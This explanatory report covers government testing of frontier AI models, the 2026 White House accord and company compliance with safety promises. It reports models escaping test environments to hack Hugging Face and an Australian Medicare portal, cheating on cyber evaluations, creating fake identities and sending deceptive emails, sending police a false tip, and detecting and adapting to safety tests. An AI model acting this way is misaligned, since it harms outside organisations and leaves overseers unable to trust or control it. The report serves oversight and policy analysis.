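Britain's AI Security Institute was also testing GPT-5.6 in July, and its experience shows that testing has risks of its own. It ran cyber evaluations of a version called GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. It gave the models internet access, as a real attacker would have, and turned off important safeguards. The models then took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Nolan. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there.

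The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its testing around October 1, after it had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Tests that closely resemble real attacks reveal more about what a model can do, but the model can also do more damage if it gets out of the test environment.

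### Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber test

In November the institute tested OpenAI's two newest Astra models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range to date. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to break into and move through. This one imitates that of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

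The designers followed many standard defensive practices. Unlike in earlier ranges, they did not plant a weak route into the network, so a model had to find its own way through. The models received no human help.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

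An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, a figure that made headlines but is far from typical. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that the model can usually succeed, though a model with a 78 percent success rate would still succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

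This ability has developed quickly. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a smaller, weakly defended range with a planted route. The institute had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer.

Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. The testers switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team to watch for intruders and respond to them. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models still had no login credentials, but began roughly where an attacker would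 be after gaining a first foothold. The test is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

Other features made the test harder or had mixed effects. The models had no internet access, so they could not look anything up or download tools. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways to break in but also less to search. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model with more time or better instructions might do more. Likewise, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with a larger budget.

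Even with these caveats, the result was useful for OpenAI's decision about how to rate the two Astra models for cybersecurity. The company rates both as "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. One criterion for that level is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The institute says its results support the rating. This is a rare case of an outside body checking a company's judgment about its own threshold.

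It is harder to tell whether the test changed the release. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on November 17. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for customers who want broader access. OpenAI may have planned these measures before the tests began. The public learned the results on December 1, two weeks after the launch.

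British testers needed only four days because the range already existed, but building it had taken five months. The American 30-day limit therefore leaves enough time to run tests that an agency has prepared, but not to design new ones if a model turns out to have unexpected abilities. The institute says it has also found that models can do more when testers let them use more computing power, so a test that is rushed or limited in computing power can underestimate the danger.

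### What testing cannot do

Testers can warn a company about a model, but neither CAISI's agreements nor section 3 of the order lets them stop its release. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such power under its voluntary partnerships either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the model had carried out more unauthorized attacks than earlier OpenAI models in the institute's pre-release simulations. It also created fake identities to deceive developers, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Another AI system simulated everything the model interacted with, so nothing it did could reach a real target.

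That decision was not necessarily reckless. The testers had turned off the filters that OpenAI designed to block such activity, so they measured what the model would attempt, not what it would achieve when a customer used it. But even a far more alarming result would have given the institute no more authority. To hold back a model that its developer wants to release, a government needs authority from a source other than a testing agreement.

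Testing by consent also misses developers that do not take part. The five companies named in NIST's two announcements do not include Meta or Amazon, although both signed the White House and Seoul commitments. Chinese developers are even harder to reach, but governments can test their open models without permission, as the American and British bodies did in a joint assessment of Kimi K3. They found it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. However, anyone can download an open model on the same day as the testers, so testing it then can help defenders prepare but cannot give them a head start over attackers.

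The models that governments can test early are also only months ahead of open models. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber performance of closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute cautions that this gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps in capability. If they do, an American lab's trusted partners will have only a few months to fix their software before attackers can download a comparable model.

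A model may also work out that it is being tested. OpenAI says its newer models often can, and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Test environments can also reveal information about the tester. In April 2026 the British institute described an experiment in which it put an open-source AI agent in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its human operator was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

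A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects some results more than others. If a model breaks into a hardened network, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it suspected a test. The main caveat is that a model can cheat by using a shortcut that would not exist in a real attack. In July, the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A failure is less informative, because the model might have held back on purpose. Good behavior is the hardest result to interpret, because a model that follows the rules during a test may break them when it believes its actions have real effects.

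Realistic test environments reduce this problem but do not remove it, so OpenAI also monitors its models during training and while its own staff use them. A government tester who receives a nearly finished model for a few weeks sees neither stage and has to rely on the company to report what happened.

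## What does the White House accord of September 2026 ask of the companies that signed it?

Six AI companies signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. They promised to monitor their frontier models during training and use, and to have people inside and outside the company check that the monitoring works. The monitoring covers stages of development that government testers rarely see. But no government body takes part in these checks, and the companies choose their own auditors.

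Trump published the accord on Truth Social, his social network, under the title "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) use that title in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Other reports, such as Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), use its subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In the accord, "super intelligence" simply means AI, so the promises already apply to existing frontier models.

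### Who signed and who did not

Four chief executives signed: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, and Elon Musk signed for xAI. xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), so the White House later listed SpaceX among the participants.

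Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, met Trump with the other executives that day, according to Rugaber and colleagues' *Read the deal* (2026). Both companies joined the earlier White House and Seoul commitments and, according to METR, have published safety frameworks, so neither objects to voluntary commitments in general. Their absence matters because they also sell other developers' models through their cloud services, and the accord does not settle whether the developer or the cloud provider should watch for misuse on those services.

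All six signatories are American. The accord therefore does nothing about Chinese developers.

### The four layers

The signatories promised "four layers of controls and audits". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording.

**Internal controls.** Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also agrees to ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that three of the signatories had recently disclosed such incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems from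 test environments, and models from Meta and OpenAI had also reached beyond their tests.

The hacking clause is the most demanding part of the accord because it commits companies to a result. If a company's model breaks into someone else's server without being instructed to, the company has failed to meet its commitment, however good its procedures were. But the word "unintended" limits the clause. A criminal who uses a model to attack a bank intends the access, so the clause arguably does not cover that attack, and the company would only have to monitor for it.

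The accord asks each company to empower an internal team to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any problems. The team needs real authority to do this. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu recounts a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A team that could raise a warning but not delay a launch might have made no difference at OpenAI.

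*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out four choices in designing an internal audit team: what it examines, whether employees or contractors do the work, how often they do it, and what sensitive information they can see. The accord puts the team inside the company and has it examine all the controls. Each company decides how often the team works and what it can see, and both affect whether it finds problems.

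Each company promises to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. In AI, an evaluator usually measures what a model can do, whereas an auditor examines a company's procedures and records. Under the accord, either one has to assess the controls, so a company could not keep this promise just by paying for a test of its model's hacking skills.

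An independent **committee of the board of directors** receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find. The committee has more power than an auditor because a board can normally overrule or dismiss a chief executive. That power is weaker if the chief executive controls the votes that elect directors, as Zuckerberg does at Meta.

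Rugaber and colleagues point out that companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord in some form, or had promised to. OpenAI's board, for example, set up a safety and security committee in 2024. But the firm promise of an outside audit goes beyond both the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments.

In other ways the accord is weaker than those earlier texts. None of its four layers mentions protecting model weights from theft or includes a threshold at which a company would stop developing a model. The signatories also did not promise to give the government access to models before release, which is still left to Order 14409 and the testing agreements.

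### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding", explaining that "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He expected the companies to police each other. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was also at the meeting, described the accord as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments.

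Neither description implies a legal duty. Duball notes that officials announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with harmful uses of AI, but those agencies pursue crimes and foreign threats, not companies that fail to hire an auditor.

Companies have a reason to expose a rival's poor safety record, since doing so may win them the rival's customers. However, they can expose only the problems they can see, and audit reports go to each company's own board. A company with the same weakness as its rival also has a good reason to stay quiet.

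Investors may be a stronger check. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it signed, so the rules against deceiving investors would cover what it tells them about its audits.

The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A company could oppose every bill to do so without contradicting this sentence. The next sentence is firmer than the 2023 commitments, which were meant to last only until regulation arrived. In it, the signatories say they are committed to the controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required of companies", so a weak law would not release them.

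Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg also called it a start. By Basu's account, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, treated it as "mission accomplished". Trump and Johnson, the two politicians at the meeting with the most influence over a future law, gave little sign that one was coming. Trump had promised earlier that day never to "stifle" the technology, and Johnson said that technological change had made the House's earlier legislative proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

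### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the signing, Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". That job went to the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He led the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, so he has experience with the rules for outside audits of public companies. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary; Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025; and Scott Kupor, who became head of the government's personnel office the same year.

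*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the SI Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. Counted from that day, the period ends on February 12, 2027.

At the same meeting, the task force agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The third area could give officials a reason to add loss of control to the risks that American testers focus on.

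Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on the accord, and Michael is building a system for companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Trump’s AI task force starts work and tells labs to report rogue behaviour* (2026). The White House said participants in the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

### The December timetable

The accord set no deadlines. On December 3 the leaders of the SI Force met the six companies and agreed on the first ones, which the White House published on X. Stan (2026) lists them in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*.

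| Deadline | What each company does |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Forms an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hires an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announces a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Has minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

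Deadlines make compliance with the accord easier to check. On January 1, a reporter can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. But the companies remain free to miss the deadlines. Semafor's report of the meeting, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called the accord "nonbinding".

Under the accord's schedule, companies hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for their controls, so an auditor who starts in early January may have nothing definite to check the controls against. The companies have promised only to "aim" to hold the board committee's first meeting by the end of January, and the committee could meet before it has received an auditor's report.

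The timetable also loosens the accord's description of the internal team. Under the accord, the team checks that a company's monitoring works, but under the timetable it monitors model safety, which is closer to running the controls than to checking them. A company could meet the December deadline by renaming the staff who already test its models, and nobody inside the company would then be checking their work.

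The timetable sets no deadline for completing an audit, reporting its results to the board, or fixing what the auditors find. It also sets no date for the signatories to agree on the shared standards they promised to develop at regular meetings. The SI Force's 120 days run out less than two weeks after the last deadline in the timetable. Unless an auditor works unusually fast, officials will have to judge the accord by whether companies have set up teams and committees, without knowing whether the controls work.

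### What a meaningful outside audit needs

An outside audit helps the public if the auditor has a standard to audit against, access to the evidence and independence from the client, and if the results are published and have consequences. The accord and its timetable provide for only some of these conditions.

| Requirement | What the accord and timetable supply |
|---|---|
| A standard | Partly: each company sets its own minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
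| Access | Not specified |
| Independence | Promised but not defined |
| Publication | None required |
| A consequence | Partly: the company must fix problems, with no deadline or outside penalty |

The standard determines what an auditor can conclude. Suppose a company uses an automated monitor to catch models that try to leave their test environment. Without a standard, the auditor can confirm that the monitor exists and is running. If the standard requires the monitor to catch 95 of 100 staged escape attempts within ten minutes, the auditor can stage the attempts and report whether the monitor passed.

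All six signatories are among the companies that METR lists as having published safety frameworks, so auditors could start from those. Outsiders cannot see whether a company follows its framework, but an auditor could check. However, the frameworks differ, so audit results for Google and xAI would not be comparable without a common standard.

Access for an audit of controls is harder to arrange than access for an ordinary model test. A tester can learn a lot about a model's abilities by sending it questions from outside, but an auditor checking whether controls work needs to see monitoring logs, incident reports and models used only inside the company, and to talk to staff without their managers present. Trump told reporters that it would be "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models. He has a point about understanding how a model works, but an auditor doesn't need to understand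 the model to establish whether an alarm went off and whether anyone responded. Security is the more serious difficulty, as it is with any outside tester.

The accord calls for an "independent" auditor, but the company selects and pays that auditor. Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, and after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to make those auditors more independent. The act bars auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, requires the lead partner to rotate, and created a board that inspects the auditors. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, so that managers do not choose who checks their work.

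The accord copies the committee but not the other protections. Its timetable also weakens the committee's role, since companies have to hire their auditors a month before the target date for the committee meeting. In a company that has no committee yet, managers will probably choose the auditor. AI auditing is a young field, and a small audit firm that depends on one or two frontier developers for most of its income would find it hard to report serious problems to them.

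The signatories say that the four layers will give the public confidence in their technology, but they did not promise to publish any audit results. The safety roadmap is the only item on the timetable that companies have to announce. Keeping parts of an audit secret is reasonable, because a list of weaknesses in a company's monitoring would help anyone trying to evade it. Financial auditors publish a short opinion and keep their working papers private. An AI auditor could likewise publish the standard it used, the access it received and its overall conclusion.

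The internal team and the board committee must both ensure that the company fixes any problems. This promise is substantial if the directors take it seriously, but no one outside the company learns whether they do. An auditor who finds that the monitor misses half of all escape attempts reports this to the committee. If the committee accepts a slow repair while the model stays on sale, the auditor can do little except resign. The accord does not require a company to tell the government about a bad audit or to delay a release because of one.

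Several of these gaps could close without a new law. The companies could agree on a common standard at one of their regular meetings, and any of them could publish its auditor's conclusions. Bills before Congress include audit duties that would make such steps compulsory.

### The case against self-policing and the case for it

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing". He told Rugaber and colleagues that the leading companies' intentions need to match the public's interest, and he pointed to the recent hacking incidents as a sign of what could go wrong on a larger scale as models improve. An outside auditor partly addresses Jia's concern because it makes the companies rely less on their own judgment, though it would do so better if the public could see the audit.

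Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, objects to the whole approach. He argues that the "only way" to reduce the harms is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, because the companies make unsafe decisions and the public suffers the consequences. The accord does little to discourage such decisions. Each company checks its own controls, but one that finds a serious flaw and delays a model while its competitors go ahead still bears the commercial loss alone.

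"Only" goes too far, though, because companies sometimes hold back without a legal order. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. But this was one decision made amid intense public attention, and it doesn't show that such restraint will last when the attention fades.

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the same university as Jia, defended the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom that innovation needs. He noted that companies also innovate in safety and security. This argument is strongest for the technical controls, because monitoring methods change quickly and a law that required a particular technique could force companies to keep using it after a better one appeared. The argument is much weaker for the audit itself, because requiring an auditor to be independent or to publish a conclusion would not limit how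 a company builds or monitors its models.

The accord could also help prepare for a law, as its sentence on codification suggests. Companies that already have auditors and board committees would find it cheaper to comply with a statute requiring them, and legislators could see which arrangements had worked before writing them into law. But if the audits remain private, Congress would have to rely mostly on the companies' own accounts of which arrangements were worth copying.

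## Have AI companies kept their promises?

The leading AI developers have kept most of their promises to publish material such as reports on new models and safety frameworks. Some published late, and several have since weakened what they published. Less visible promises, above all the one to protect model weights, are much harder to verify. With no official checks on the White House commitments, most of the evidence comes from academics, nonprofits and journalists.

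### The study of the White House commitments

The most thorough assessment is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applies those questions to all 16 signatories. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, runs a program to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

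A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it did what the question described. The researchers did not use leaks, news reports or outside analysis, and they counted only what they had gathered by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

Disagreement on a quarter of the scores is high for yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues attribute much of it to the commitments' vague wording. For example, companies promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what that would involve. Meta earned the point for its partnerships with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

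The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple came last with four points (13 percent), but it had signed only five months before the cutoff, while the other companies had signed at least 15 months before it.

Anthropic's result shows how a score adds up.

| Commitment | Anthropic's points | Average of all 16 companies |
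|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| Model-weight security | 2 of 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 of 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking | 4 of 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | 35% |
| **Total** | **24 of 30** | **53%** |

The researchers gave Anthropic all four watermarking points because it made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Without those four questions, its score would be 20 of 26, or 77 percent. Giving full marks in such cases also explains much of the very high average for watermarking.

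Anthropic lost a point on weight security because its policy described tools for managing access but did not specify that they restricted access to the weights. It lost three more on the commitment to address society's greatest challenges, one because its courses on using Claude were not aimed at students or workers. Every question counts equally, so losing these three points lowered Anthropic's total as much as having no protection for its weights would have. The scores on individual commitments are therefore more informative about safety than the total.

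Model-weight security had the lowest average score. The paper gives two figures for it, 17 percent in the summary and 23 percent in the results. The figures differ because of Palantir. The summary lists it among eleven companies with no points for weight security, but the score tables give it all three points. Recalculating the average with each score produces the two published figures. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had not published sufficient evidence of any of the three protections.

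Some of those ten, such as Salesforce, were not mainly model developers and had less to protect. But Meta was among them, and the commitment covers even Meta's open models until the company releases them.

### Why a zero does not prove a broken promise

Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish information about their conduct. A company that guarded its model weights extremely well but published nothing about it could score zero. It might have a good reason not to publish, because a detailed description of its defenses could help an attacker.

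The study's scores can also be too high. Anthropic earned its point on insider threats because a published policy indicated that the company had a program to detect them. The researchers could not test whether the program would catch a disloyal employee. The scores therefore measure how well companies document their compliance, and a company's actual conduct could be better or worse.

Wang and colleagues respond that it is fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these commitments publicly and have expressed support for transparency. This is a stronger argument about the policy than about any particular company. A government that asks companies to protect model weights better wants to know whether a foreign intelligence service could steal them. If nobody can check whether a company has kept its promise to protect them, officials learn little from the promise.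 It may still help the company's head of security argue for a larger budget, but the government cannot tell whether that has happened or plan around it.

Companies could disclose more without giving away their defenses. At least one signatory had publicly documented each of the three protections for weights, so others could probably do the same. The researchers recommend more precise commitments, suited to each company's role in the industry, and a public report on what each company has done, for example six months after signing.

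Such a report could also help show whether the commitments changed what companies do, which the scores don't show. OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing their models for dangerous capabilities before July 2023, so a company that earns a point for red-teaming might have done it without the promise.

### What companies do well

Companies did well at describing their products. All 16 signatories reported what their main models could do, and every one except Apple listed uses it considered inappropriate. Both kinds of information have commercial value, since customers want to know what a model can do and a list of prohibited uses may protect the company if someone misuses it. The eight companies that made audio or image models also did well on watermarking, averaging 84 percent, and many of them followed a shared industry standard.

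The companies building the most capable models did better than the rest. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten signatories. The overall average of 53 percent therefore understates compliance among the companies whose models posed the greatest risks. But it also leaves out xAI, which never signed the White House commitments.

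Even the leading companies had gaps in their testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for red-teaming that covered every danger on the White House list. They were also the only two to get the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their 2024 testing agreements. More developers signed such agreements in 2026, so a new study would probably give more companies that point.

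### What companies do when someone is watching

The Seoul safety frameworks were due by February 10, 2025, the first day of the Paris summit. Governments and reporters there would notice which companies had not published one. Several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs only in the days before the deadline. The table, based on lists by METR, shows where the sixteen original signatories stood soon after it.

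| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published a draft | xAI |
| Published a similar document that METR did not count | IBM, Samsung |
| No published framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Magic and Nvidia, which signed later, published frameworks too. METR listed the same twelve companies in December 2025 as in early 2025, so none of the remaining signatories had published a framework in the ten months after the summit. xAI had promised to finish its draft within three months but did not publish the final version until August.

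The companies promised to publish a framework and to include certain content in it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, checked each part of the promise separately. According to EIN Presswire's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), it found that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part as written. Meta could therefore appear on METR's list of companies with frameworks and still fall short by the Midas Project's standard.

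Some companies later loosened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready in advance. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

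The Seoul commitments allow companies to revise their frameworks, so a revision does not in itself break them. Removing a commitment to pause is harder to defend, because the Seoul stopping rule still applies after a framework changes. A company would break that rule if it could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds but went ahead because a competitor had done so.

#### Google's missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

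The best-known dispute about a late safety report concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on March 25, 2025, and promoted it as its most capable yet, but did not release a model card, a document describing a model's safety tests and limitations, with it. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental, and it published a short model card about three weeks after the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

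The case against Google is stronger under the White House commitments, which call for a report on each significant new public release within their scope. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to be open about how they apply their frameworks, but with no deadline for a report on each model. Google was advertising the model as better than its rivals, so it could hardly argue that the model was not powerful enough to be covered by the White House commitments. Calling a release experimental is a weak defense under either text if the public can already use the model, because the label does not prevent anyone from using it to help with a cyberattack.

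Wang and colleagues gave Google six of the seven points for public reporting. This score is compatible with the dispute because their cutoff came three months before the release, and they checked whether reports existed, not whether they came out on time.

#### The scorecard of July 2026

The most recent independent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, with scores of 2.28 and 2.01 according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

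Companies did worst on existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of AI systems far more capable than today's. No company scored above a D+, and six of the nine failed. The top grade for information sharing, by contrast, was a B+.

OpenAI could score 83 percent in the earlier study and still get a C from the institute because Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had documented what they promised, while the institute's reviewers judged whether the companies' practices were good enough. A company can keep an undemanding promise and still get a poor grade. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its standard is demanding, and some of the companies would dispute it.

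Publicity from scorecards may encourage companies to disclose more. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) reports that five leading companies answered the institute's survey for the first time for the December 2025 edition. Their answers made public information that they had not previously released.

#### How quickly companies disclosed the incidents of 2026

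In 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted against real organizations during training and testing. This tested whether the companies would promptly disclose embarrassing incidents.

| Incident | Date of event | Date government was told | Date of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model breaches Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | September 10 | September 23, by Australia's prime minister |
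| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | A weekend in July | Hugging Face told police before it knew the source; no date found for OpenAI | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI |
| Anthropic model sends police in Philadelphia a false tip | July 18 | No exact date found; police criticized a two-month delay | October 9 |
| Other cases in Anthropic's October report, some on government websites | No dates found | No dates found | October 9 |

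OpenAI's fastest disclosure was of the Hugging Face incident, which it had the least chance of keeping quiet. Its models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They broke out of the test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold relevant material and took information that raised their scores, as Booth (2026) explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. Hugging Face noticed the attack and described it publicly without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later.

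An internal OpenAI model with fewer safeguards than the company's public products hacked Australia's Medicare statistics portal while researching medical spending and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. Nobody outside the company had noticed it, and OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency that runs the portal, by writing to an email address for security tips from the public.

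OpenAI published a detailed report on the Hugging Face breach on August 26, during those 29 days, which Sabin (2026) covers in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. The public already knew about that breach, but the Australian government still had not heard about the incident in its own systems. OpenAI has since said it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

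Australian officials added to the delay. Staff did not see the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public at the United Nations. OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), five days later.

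OpenAI was even slower to acknowledge another incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story. The company then agreed that such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

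Anthropic's record fits this pattern less neatly, because the company disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was supposed to invent and carry out tasks on random web pages. Its instructions ruled out creating accounts and entering personal data but not submitting forms, so it filled in a form about an unsolved homicide, claiming that it might have seen someone near the scene. The police had treated the tip as spam and might never have learned that an AI model wrote it if Anthropic had kept quiet. Anthropic also disclosed several more serious cases in the same report, including some in which its models exploited flaws in outside servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

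Still, Anthropic made these disclosures when the whole industry was under scrutiny. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), it first reported on July 30 that its models had entered outside systems. OpenAI had made its admission about Hugging Face nine days earlier. Anthropic might have reported the incidents anyway. In April, before any of this attention, it had disclosed that a model called Mythos had gained unauthorized access during internal use, which one of its researchers discovered when the model emailed him.

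None of these delays clearly broke a promise, because neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for telling a victim or a government about an incident. State law did not require disclosure either. Booth reports that the California and New York laws require it only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

### What outsiders cannot see

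Outsiders learn about an incident only if the company detects and reports it, or if someone else notices. As many as 54 of the 83 days between the Medicare breach and the email passed before OpenAI's security team documented the breach. A rule requiring companies to report incidents within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened only the remaining 29 days.

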